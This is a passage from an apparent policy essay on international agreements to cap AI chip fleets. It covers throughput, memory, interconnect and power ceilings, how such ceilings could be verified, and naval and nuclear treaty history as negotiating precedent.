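Hardware ceilings might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The size of the slowdown would depend on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and nobody has tested that under a real limit.

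Aarne and Petrie argue instead that algorithmic advances usually help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so the best-equipped developers stay ahead and can use their models to defend against everyone else's. On this view, an agreement has to govern only the frontier as it advances and doesn't need to keep any particular capability out of reach forever.

This argument is good for criminals or small states with a few thousand chips, but much weaker for an agreement meant to slow the United States and China together, since algorithmic progress would take both countries past the level they had agreed to avoid. A country that kept an algorithmic discovery secret would also gain an advantage without adding a chip. Aarne and Petrie want thresholds monitored and renegotiated as technology changes, but they acknowledge that this requires the continuing consent of any country that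 can make its own chips.

### Making a leak expensive

A defender of ceilings can reply that a ceiling is still useful if getting around it is expensive. This argument is stronger for a treaty than for a fishery. When a salmon boat's owner buys extra gear to replace lost tonnage, economists count the wasted money as harm, but a government trying to slow a rival has no reason to mind such waste. Boyce notes that limits on inputs create no rents but do tend to lengthen the fishing season, so the fleet takes longer to catch the same fish. A similar delay would count as success for an agreement to slow AI.

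One way to judge whether getting around a ceiling would be expensive is to look at what buyers choose when there is no ceiling. A ceiling on DRAM bandwidth would push buyers towards SRAM chips, which they already want. Ali and colleagues report that Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of inference capacity, which would run about 30,000 of its wafer-scale SRAM chips at 25 kW each. OpenAI can buy as many ordinary GPUs as it can afford, so it must consider the Cerebras chips worth their price for at least some work.

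Developers could train the same large model to the same quality over fast links and over slow ones, then compare the chip-hours. A limit on links would achieve little if the slow-link run took 5% more chip-hours, but would be well worth having if it took five times as many. DiLoCo's results suggest the increase is small when there are only a few groups of chips. Results for a hundred groups and a frontier-sized model would be much more informative.

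Aarne and Petrie argue that the American thresholds of October 2023 covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal ways round the rules. They overlook the H20, which Nvidia went on selling legally in large numbers. But black-market prices are evidence for their conclusion. Chinese buyers have paid five to six times the American price for smuggled servers, and few would do that if the legal substitutes were nearly as good.

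An agreement can also make exempt chips harder to use in clusters. Top gaming chips are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, since anyone buying enough for a large cluster would be conspicuous. They suggest that a small tax on fast networking, or on the ability to run arbitrary software, could steer most consumer chips towards designs that are hard to use in clusters.

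Of the ways around the limits, better algorithms are the one whose cost is hardest to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how much research the next improvement will take. Fisheries regulators make up for gaps in their lists of restrictions by also limiting the catch. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms would weaken that limit too.

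## What would it take to verify several ceilings at once?

Ceilings on throughput, memory and rated power all depend on the same two facts: what each type of chip can do, and how many of each type a country has. If a country has *n* chips of each type *i*, and each chip has a rating *r* for some property, then

$$\text{fleet total} = \sum_i n_i r_i.$$

Inspectors who have counted the chips to verify a throughput ceiling can use the same count to verify a ceiling on any other property listed on the datasheet. Interconnect and measured power take more work to verify, because they depend on how the owner has wired the chips and how heavily the owner uses them.

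### What the factory fixes and what the operator can change

| Ceiling | What inspectors must establish | Fixed at manufacture | Open to change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Rating and number of chips | Arithmetic units and number formats | Number of chips, clock speed |
| Memory | Capacity, bandwidth and number of chips | Memory in the package | Extra memory reached over external links |
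| Interconnect | Speed of each chip's links, and what they connect to | Number and top speed of the links | Cables, switches and network cards |
| Power | Rating and number of chips, or a meter reading | Roughly, the most a chip can draw | Power settings, cooling, extra supply lines |

Some choices made at the factory can be changed later. Nvidia made the H20 by disabling arithmetic units, so inspectors would want proof that nobody could turn them back on. Cerebras doubled the bandwidth of its wafer-sized chip without changing the silicon. A test therefore has to find the fastest a chip can run, regardless of the setting its owner declares.

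Counting chips is the most mature part of verification, and Scher and Thiergart think countries could start within a year. Each chip would have a unique identifier, a registry would record its owner and location, and inspectors would check that a random sample of the listed chips was where it should be. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, a sample of *s* chips has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s* probability of including at least one missing chip. When 1% are missing, that probability is 95% for a sample of 300, whether the fleet has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. Cameras could then show whether anyone swapped chips or changed the wiring between visits.

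A sample from the registry can't reveal chips that were never registered. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem that a state can easily show that a declared object exists but can hardly prove that it has no undeclared ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the checks in eight proposals for AI agreements or for verifying them. Inspectors and registries are the most common.

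| Check | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Limits on bandwidth or latency | 5 |
| Power monitoring to find hidden sites | 5 |
| Sensors outside the chip | 4 |
| Limits on operation rate or number format | 2 |

The taxonomy has no category for memory limits. It also treats power monitoring mainly as a way to find secret data centres, which works poorly for small ones. Satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Any fleet total therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

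Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers physical inspection and rough power monitoring usable now, and a chip registry achievable in the near term. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips could report operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Laboratory tests under the January 2026 rule

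The nearest working example of a check on several properties at once is the test that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires before AI chips can go to China under its January 2026 rule. The testing laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo may control the laboratory. The laboratory can't own a stake in the buyer, the exporter or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

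The laboratory confirms that the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. This one-sided test suits a ceiling, since a chip that is slower than declared does no harm. Exporters must also declare the chip's peak power, but the rule doesn't list power among the properties to confirm. The laboratory's general duty to check the application might still cover it.

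Every shipment needs a review, but the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't submit only its slowest chips.

The testing ends when the chips leave the United States, so it can't show whether the buyer later runs them faster, joins them into a larger cluster or passes them on. After export, the rule relies on paperwork about the buyer's security, its customer screening procedures, and any remote users in China and seven other places. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that the two buyers had empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers, which even a perfect laboratory test of the chips would not have detected.

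The scheme has also seen little use. In July 2026, the head of the Bureau told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A limited number reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

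Two rivals could copy the four measurements and the sampling method, but they would have to agree on a different laboratory. China would hardly trust an American laboratory to certify American chips, so both sides would probably want their own experts at every test.

### A prototype of interconnect limits

An owner can rewire a cluster long after any laboratory test, so inspectors have to keep checking the connections. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a prototype that checks them by measuring traffic. The prototype, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), is meant to let servers run models while preventing them from training one together.

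A 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s. A program on each server recorded traffic every 15 seconds and sent the figures to a database, which raised an alert if traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or totalled more than 2 GB in an hour.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
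| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s on average |

DiLoCo cut a training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still far above the threshold, and the system detected the run.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, about 3,000 times tighter than the 25 Gbit/s test in the If Anyone Builds It draft. In the earlier example, ten groups of 16 H100s that exchanged updates every 500 steps kept 98.5% of their full speed under the draft's limit. If each group could send only 1 MB/s, every exchange would take about 70 hours and the groups would keep about 17% of their full speed. Exchanging every 5,000 steps would raise that to about 68%, but the copies of the model would drift much further apart.

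The same limit could be too tight for legitimate work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s for its text alone. Loading a 140 GB model at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. An agreement would therefore need an exception for loading models, perhaps through a server that the inspectors control.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses. They call the software version "trivially spoofable" because the owner's machines measure and report the traffic. The monitor covered only some of the possible connections, and an owner could hide short bursts between its 15-second samples until the hourly total revealed them. Tests on four GPUs with small models are also weak evidence about a large data centre. The tests left out reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model, and LoRA, which trains only a small fraction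 of a model's weights. Both might need much less traffic than ordinary training.

A version fit for a treaty would need hardware that the owner can't reprogram. The engineering firm Amodo has taken a step toward this by building a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors.

### False alarms and tolerances

Every measurement has some error, so inspectors must allow a margin above each ceiling before they report a violation. If a compliant country has a chance α of a false alarm on each of *k* independent checks, then

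$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five checks have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. Repeating all five every quarter raises that chance to 64% over a year.

Wider margins reduce false alarms but let a cheating country exceed the ceilings by more without being detected. The figures below assume that each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3%, and that a compliant country is exactly at every ceiling.

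| Margin above each ceiling | False alarm on one check | False alarm on any of five | Excess on one property that inspectors catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 5% | 22.6% | 9.9% |
| 7.0% | 1% | 4.9% | 11.9% |
| 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.2% |

Widening the margin from 4.9% to 7.0% is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of a false alarm from 23% to 5% and loosens the ceiling by only about 2%, or roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents on a limit of a million. But the margin grows in proportion to the measurement error. If the error were 10% instead of 3%, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% would require a margin of 23%, or 230,000 H100-equivalents.

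A country can also protect itself from false alarms by staying a little below the limits. At the 4.9% margin, a fleet 3% below every ceiling would have a 2% chance of a false alarm on the five checks.

The 23% is probably too high, because the errors are not fully independent. Inspectors who miscount the chips will get throughput, memory and rated power all wrong. If all five errors always occurred together, the chance of a false alarm would remain 5%.

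Continuous monitoring creates far more opportunities for error. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since measured them for one Nvidia H200, using a sensor clamped to its power supply. Kimpson trained a detector to recognize the permitted work and set its threshold to flag 5% of five-second readings in a calibration recording. On a separate day, the detector flagged 0.6% of readings while the chip generated text and 0.1% while it was idle.

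The system raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive readings looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Setting the threshold anywhere from 1% to 10% made little difference.

Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be a serious problem for a large fleet, because a million chips would produce more than 110,000 an hour. The chip was idle for most of the permitted recording, so the rate on busy chips is much less certain. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which calls for an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

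### Checking one measurement against another

Extra measurements can also expose a false declaration, because throughput, memory and power must be physically consistent with each other. For example, a site might declare 10,000 H20s but contain 10,000 H100s.

| | Declared: 10,000 H20s | Actual: 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, H100-equivalents | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Memory capacity | 960 TB | 800 TB |
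| Memory bandwidth | 40,000 TB/s | 33,500 TB/s |
| Most the chips can draw | 4 MW | 7 MW |

A simple count finds the declared number of chips, and both memory totals are below the declared figures, but the site has nearly seven times its declared throughput. If a meter on the chips' power supply reads 6 MW, the declaration must be false, even if the meter is off by 5%, because the declared 10,000 H20s can't draw more than 4 MW.

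A meter for the whole site is less decisive, because it includes cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. If those double the total, the site could draw up to 8 MW with H20s and 14 MW with H100s. A reading of 12 MW would show that the declaration of H20s was false, but 7 MW would be consistent with either chip. The owner could also limit each H100 to 400 W to match the declared power, at some loss of speed. The inspectors would then need another measurement, such as an arithmetic test on a random sample of the chips.

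According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip could require redesigned servers and thousands of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat it gives off.

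Power draw is a much weaker guide to how many calculations chips have done than to which chips are present, but verifying a hardware ceiling requires only the second, easier judgement. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. In the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the same period at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Extra information, such as the results of re-running the declared work, reduced it to 0.059.

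Cross-checking can also reduce false alarms without wider margins. If inspectors make a formal complaint only when at least two of the five checks fail, the chance that a compliant country faces one falls from 23% to 2.3%. They would miss some violations that affect only one property, so a single failed check should still lead them to measure again. The rule prevents fewer false alarms when one mistake, such as a wrong chip count, affects several checks.

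### What inspections reveal

A rival learns more about the site from each property that inspectors measure. The number of chips shows how much work the site can do, the memory shows how large a model it can run, and the wiring shows how many chips can work on one job.

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented or damaged earlier agreements. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, in part because effective inspections could have revealed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to revealing where all their AI chips are, since an enemy could use the locations to plan an attack.

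The damage depends on how much detail a measurement records. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor records the amount of traffic but not its content, and a monthly electricity reading reveals little about any one job. Kimpson's sensor takes about 200,000 readings a second, so it can distinguish different kinds of work. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that worked out the structure of AI models from a GPU's magnetic field or its memory traffic. Inspectors who only have to enforce hardware ceilings can use coarser instruments, which reveal less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting the owner open a random sample of the measuring devices to check for hidden functions.

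### The best ceiling to add to throughput

If an agreement already limits total throughput, memory bandwidth is probably the best single ceiling to add. Inspectors would already know the type and number of chips, so they would need only one more laboratory test for each chip model and no new access to data centres. They would learn little that was secret, because manufacturers usually publish each chip's memory bandwidth. The ceiling would stop a country from replacing H100s with H20s to get eight times the memory bandwidth, but SRAM chips would still need their own sublimit.

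A ceiling on rated power would be just as easy to check, but in the earlier example it still allowed a fleet of H20s to have about twice the memory bandwidth of the H100s. It would also heavily restrict China's less efficient chips. Power is more useful as a cross-check, and an agreement can require meters without setting a power limit.

Interconnect is the most expensive of the four limits to verify, because owners can change the wiring at any site on any day. An interconnect limit would be the better choice only if both governments feared large training runs much more than large numbers of AI agents, and engineers could build a limiter that owners couldn't bypass.

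## Is one simple number easier to agree on than several ceilings?

Adding a memory bandwidth limit to a throughput ceiling makes little extra work for inspectors, but it gives negotiators a second number to agree on. A single number is easier to explain and to defend at home, while several numbers give each side something to trade. The naval powers tried both approaches between 1921 and 1930. A simple ratio worked for battleships. For cruisers, they tried a single total and then a formula, and both failed before separate ceilings succeeded.

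### Focal points

A focal point is an outcome that stands out enough that each side expects the other to settle on it. The idea comes from the economist Schelling (1980), who asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner they couldn't talk to. Each wrote down a claim, and both got nothing if the claims totaled more than $100. Thirty-six of the 40 claimed $50.

In another version, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill. Twelve of 16 chose shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an even split.

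Schelling thought governments needed focal points even though they can talk to each other. Each side would usually accept less than it demands, and the other side knows it, so a side that gives ground needs an obvious place to stop. A negotiator who retreats from 60% can hold at 50%, but at 49% looks ready to keep going. Equal shares, round numbers, precedents and existing levels all provide such stopping places. Schelling's evidence was informal, consisting of a few small questionnaires and his own observation of real bargains. He mentions oil royalties in the Middle East, which converged quickly on 50-50 after the Second World War.

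Even a single AI number has several possible focal points. Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold 10 million H100-equivalents between them. Four simple principles would divide the total very differently:

| Principle | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 5 million | 5 million |
| Present fleets, at 9 to 1 | 9 million | 1 million |
| Economic output | About 6 million | About 4 million |
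| Population | About 2 million | About 8 million |

Bargaining experiments show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that an even split can stand out, but so can the agreement with the largest total payoff. With four ceilings instead of one, and these four principles to choose from for each, there would be 256 combinations, few of them obvious.

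The tax experiment suggests that extra detail may push negotiators towards the crudest deal more than it prevents one. For AI hardware, the crudest deal would be equal ceilings on everything. If those ceilings were set in the proportions of Nvidia's NVL72, a Huawei fleet would hit another ceiling at 43% of the permitted throughput.

Schelling also noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can add definitions and data until it is no longer obvious. A government that wanted no cap could therefore ask for more ceilings in the name of thoroughness.

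### Battleships by ratio, cruisers without limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) describes two American plans that used this ratio. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, wanted to keep building until the United States and Britain had a million tons each and Japan had 600,000. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed stopping construction at about half those levels. His plan also had an obvious stopping point, the ships that already existed. The powers signed less than three months after the conference opened.

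To win Japan's acceptance of the ratio, the United States also had to promise not to build new fortifications or naval bases west of Hawaii, Alaska and Panama. The ratio was also less exact than it looked. In 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their battleships by a different definition of a ton, and that the true total was about 604,000 tons, which made the ratio closer to 6:5:3.

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Navies then built cruisers up to those limits. By 1927, the British Empire was building 13 cruisers with eight-inch guns, Japan had eight under way or planned, and Congress had authorised eight. Time reported that year that the size limit had produced "a new type of super-cruiser". An American naval designer later called the eight-inch cruiser an artificial type, because designers had sacrificed armour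 for speed and heavy guns. Nvidia's engineers made similar compromises when they designed chips to fit export thresholds.

The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the ratio to cruisers. The Americans proposed a single cruiser total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. Britain asked for at least 70 cruisers, which the Americans estimated at 600,000 tons, and wanted separate classes with a tight limit on the heavy ones. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and bases worldwide, so it preferred many small ships. The United States had few bases and preferred fewer ships with a longer range. Equal totals were an obvious focal point, but the two countries couldn't agree on what a ton of each type was worth. The talks failed after six weeks.

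### The yardstick

In 1929 the Americans proposed a "yardstick", a weighted index that would convert different cruisers into equivalent tons. At first it seemed to solve the problem. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* includes a July 1929 letter in which Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wrote that "we now only need the yardstick" to complete an agreement.

Secretary of State Henry Stimson set out the principles in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with eight-inch guns would be the standard. The two sides would measure other cruisers by displacement, age and guns, but not by speed or armour. That reduced the dispute to two discounts, one for age and one for smaller guns.

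American and British officials disagreed about the discounts, and so did the Americans among themselves. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading expert on arms limitation, valued a six-inch gun almost as highly as an eight-inch one, at 0.96, because it fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board put the figure at 50%. By Jones's figures, a new 7,000-ton cruiser with six-inch guns would count as 7,000 × 0.96, or 6,720 equivalent tons. MacDonald thought one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones, which would make each small one worth only 2,200 to 4,000 tons. Each man put a high value on the ships that the other country wanted. Jones and the Board also kept their values secret from the British, so the two governments weren't really negotiating over a shared formula.

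Britain and the United States narrowed the gap by bargaining over ships instead of the yardstick. Britain came down to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. By September, according to a State Department telegram, the experts disagreed only on whether three of the American cruisers should carry eight-inch guns. The General Board wanted 21 such ships and MacDonald would accept 18. At the London conference in February 1930, Stimson spoke of the yardstick's "futility", and Jones replied that it had only ever applied to particular programmes at a particular time. The treaty set separate tonnage ceilings for heavy and light cruisers and allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers.

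This is a good argument against an index but a weaker one for separate ceilings, because the politics had also changed. Herbert Hoover and MacDonald had both come to power in 1929 and wanted a deal. Andrade concluded in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that the deeper the antagonism between countries, the less likely naval disarmament was to succeed. The yardstick was also useful while it stayed vague, because it let both governments announce that they agreed on equality and resume talks before either had to accept the other's definition of it.

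### How long the nuclear treaties took

At first sight, the nuclear treaties suggest that longer lists of limits take longer to negotiate:

| Agreement | Negotiations | Time | Main numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 2.5 years | 3 |
| SALT II | November 1972 to June 1979 | 6.5 years | 5 |
| START I | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9 years | 6 |
| New START | May 2009 to April 2010 | 11 months | 3 |

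Politics explains much of the difference. The Soviet Union broke off the START talks in November 1983, when American medium-range missiles arrived in Europe, and the two foreign ministers didn't agree on a way to resume until January 1985. Disputes over President Reagan's missile defence programme caused further delay. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the nine years as "intermittent negotiation". The SALT II talks continued through two changes of president. New START had as many main limits as SALT I but took less than half the time to negotiate, partly because its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I.

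Complexity still slowed negotiations. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and Brezhnev settled two equal totals in two days, after Kissinger had prepared the ground in Moscow the month before. Turning those totals into a treaty took four and a half more years of argument over which weapons they covered. But SALT I was quick partly because it left out MIRVs and bombers, so some of the time spent on SALT II went to issues that SALT I had postponed.

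### Trading one ceiling for another

Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect that several ceilings are easier to agree on than one number. If two governments care about different things, each can give way on what it values less, which negotiators call logrolling.

Suppose the United States and China are considering equal ceilings on throughput and on power. The throughput ceiling would restrict the United States more because it has more chips, while the power ceiling would restrict China more because it has more spare electricity. The invented scores below show how much better or worse off each ceiling would leave each government, including the benefit of restraining its rival.

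| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput ceiling alone | −3 | +6 |
| Power ceiling alone | +5 | −4 |
| Both ceilings | +2 | +2 |

Either ceiling alone would fail, because one government would be worse off than with no agreement. Both would accept the package. In general, if ceiling *i* is worth *a*ᵢ to one side and *b*ᵢ to the other, a package is acceptable when

$$\sum_i a_i > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i b_i > 0,$$

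even if every single ceiling in it would hurt somebody.

Suppose a package of two ceilings is worth +2 each to the United States and China. Adding a limit on interconnect worth −4 to the United States and +1 to China would leave the United States at −2. The negotiators could drop the third ceiling or set it too high to matter, but China might insist on it. Governments can also exaggerate their losses. If China claimed that the power ceiling was worth −7 to it instead of −4, the two-ceiling package would appear to leave it 1 worse off, and it could demand compensation it didn't need. Each extra ceiling gives governments another chance to bluff, because only the government affected really knows how much it would lose.

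The 1930 cruiser settlement was a trade of this kind. According to the tonnages in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Britain accepted 33,200 fewer tons of heavy cruisers than the United States and got 48,700 more tons of light cruisers. Japan got about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70% in light ones. The five heavy cruisers that the United States would give up under Stimson's proposals existed only as blueprints, according to a New Zealand newspaper, the Poverty Bay Herald (1930). That made them easier to concede than ships already built.

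Hoover and Stimson also found a way to make unequal lists look fair. Under their "Optional Duplication", as Time called it in 1930, each country could copy the other's cruiser fleet exactly. A government that complained about its rival's allowance could take the same one, so the two countries did not have to agree on how many light cruisers equalled a heavy one. The final treaty kept this option for the United States. That option explains the treaty's odd exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers.

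The same option could work for AI chips, but only if each list of limits allowed more than the other in some respect. In the earlier example of unequal ceilings, both sides had the same throughput limit and China had higher limits on power and memory, so the United States would always choose the Chinese list. For there to be a real choice, the list with more power and memory would need a lower throughput limit. Even then, China could make little use of the American list unless it could buy chips as efficient as Nvidia's.

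Governments don't always trade an advantage in one limit for a disadvantage in another. Before Vladivostok, American and Soviet negotiators considered allowing the Soviet Union more launchers in return for more American missiles with MIRVs. They chose equal totals for both, which Ford could defend more easily at home. But a simple ratio is harder to defend when it is obviously unequal. EBSCO describes Japan as unhappy with its second-class status under the naval treaties, whose success was short-lived.

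### Who wants one ceiling, and who wants several?

Most people who have drafted AI treaties want one main number. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a ceiling on the operations in a training run or on a cluster's operations per second. They accept that memory and interconnect affect what a cluster can do, but find these measures too complex and variable for a clear trigger and would use them for secondary checks.

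Their argument is sound when applied to how memory limits a particular training run, because that depends on the model and the software. It is much weaker when applied to a ceiling on rated memory bandwidth, which is listed on datasheets, as throughput is.

The If Anyone Builds It draft has one hardware threshold, for clusters, and bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, an older draft written with the campaigner Andrea Miotti, also starts its ban at 10²⁴ operations but sets no limit on hardware.

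Agreeing to use one number leaves most of the disagreement about its size unresolved. Both drafts use powers of ten, which are natural focal points, but neighbouring ones are a factor of ten apart. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to set the training ceiling at 10²⁵ operations and the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. That cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s, or 6,300 times the threshold in the If Anyone Builds It draft. The two drafts' limits of 10²⁴ also differ, because the older draft counts 32-bit operations and the newer one counts the higher of two totals, one in 16-bit equivalents and the other in whatever format the developer uses.

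American officials and lawmakers have gone furthest towards setting several limits, with the April 2025 thresholds and Representative Moolenaar's proposal, but both cover only what China may buy.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed disrupting AI supply chains through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion, and the Chinese government has since objected to the chip measures in Congress on similar grounds. These objections concern limits imposed by others, so they don't show which form of mutual limit China might accept.

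China has a reason to prefer a single ceiling on throughput, set at the same total for both countries. That would remove the American lead without penalising Huawei's chips for needing more power and memory. The United States has a reason to want limits on power and memory as well, because those would penalise Huawei's chips. Either government could present its preference as a matter of principle, with China citing simplicity and the United States citing thoroughness.

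### Headline numbers, schedules and commissions

One compromise is a simple headline limit with a technical annex. The treaty could state that neither country may have more AI hardware than the equivalent of a million H100s. The annex would convert this into 15.8 billion TPP of throughput, 3.35 million TB/s of memory bandwidth and 700 MW of rated power. One reference chip would set all three limits, and the public could understand the result. Dawes urged that the final document be one that people could read and understand, as reported in the Thames Star's *DAWES' NAVAL "YARDSTICK"* (1929).

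With a single number, the hard part is choosing the reference chip. An H20 fleet has eight times the memory bandwidth of an H100 fleet with the same throughput, so choosing the H20 would raise the memory bandwidth ceiling eightfold. The annex would also have to specify the number format, because a Rubin counts as more than twice as many H100s when measured by TPP as when measured by 16-bit throughput. Governments should therefore finish the annex before they announce the headline number. Otherwise they could repeat the problem of 1922, when the naval ratio looked settled although Britain was measuring its battleships in different tons.

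*If Anyone Builds It* leaves many details to annexes and gives its proposed international agency power to restrict chips' memory bandwidth, number formats and links, which the agency could use to separate permitted work from forbidden training. A draft that appears to set one hardware limit could therefore set four in practice.

Governments could also start with a throughput ceiling and add others later. That is roughly what happened with warships, and the delay made agreement harder. By the time the London treaty limited cruisers, eight years after the Washington treaty, the American programme alone had grown to 23 heavy cruisers, and each navy had ships and plans to defend. The Washington treaty required another conference by 1931, but it set no limits that would apply if a conference failed.

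Waiting would do more harm with chips, because at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, world AI capacity would increase about sixfold in 18 months. The first agreement would be safer if it specified the number and starting date for a memory bandwidth ceiling, which would take effect unless both sides agreed to change it.

A standing commission could revise the limits as chips and algorithms change. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of the agency could change the cluster threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want quick revisions.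 They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update thresholds without a full parliamentary vote, and suggest lowering a limit when developers reach the same capabilities with less computing.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let six other countries change the size of its fleet. A commission of the two alone would be easier to accept, but each could block any revision. The default when they disagree would then matter more than the commission's powers. If the old ceilings stayed in force, they would in effect loosen every year as algorithms improved, and the country that benefited most would have no reason to compromise. If the ceilings instead fell by a fixed percentage each year unless both sides agreed otherwise, a country that wanted more room would have to offer something in return.
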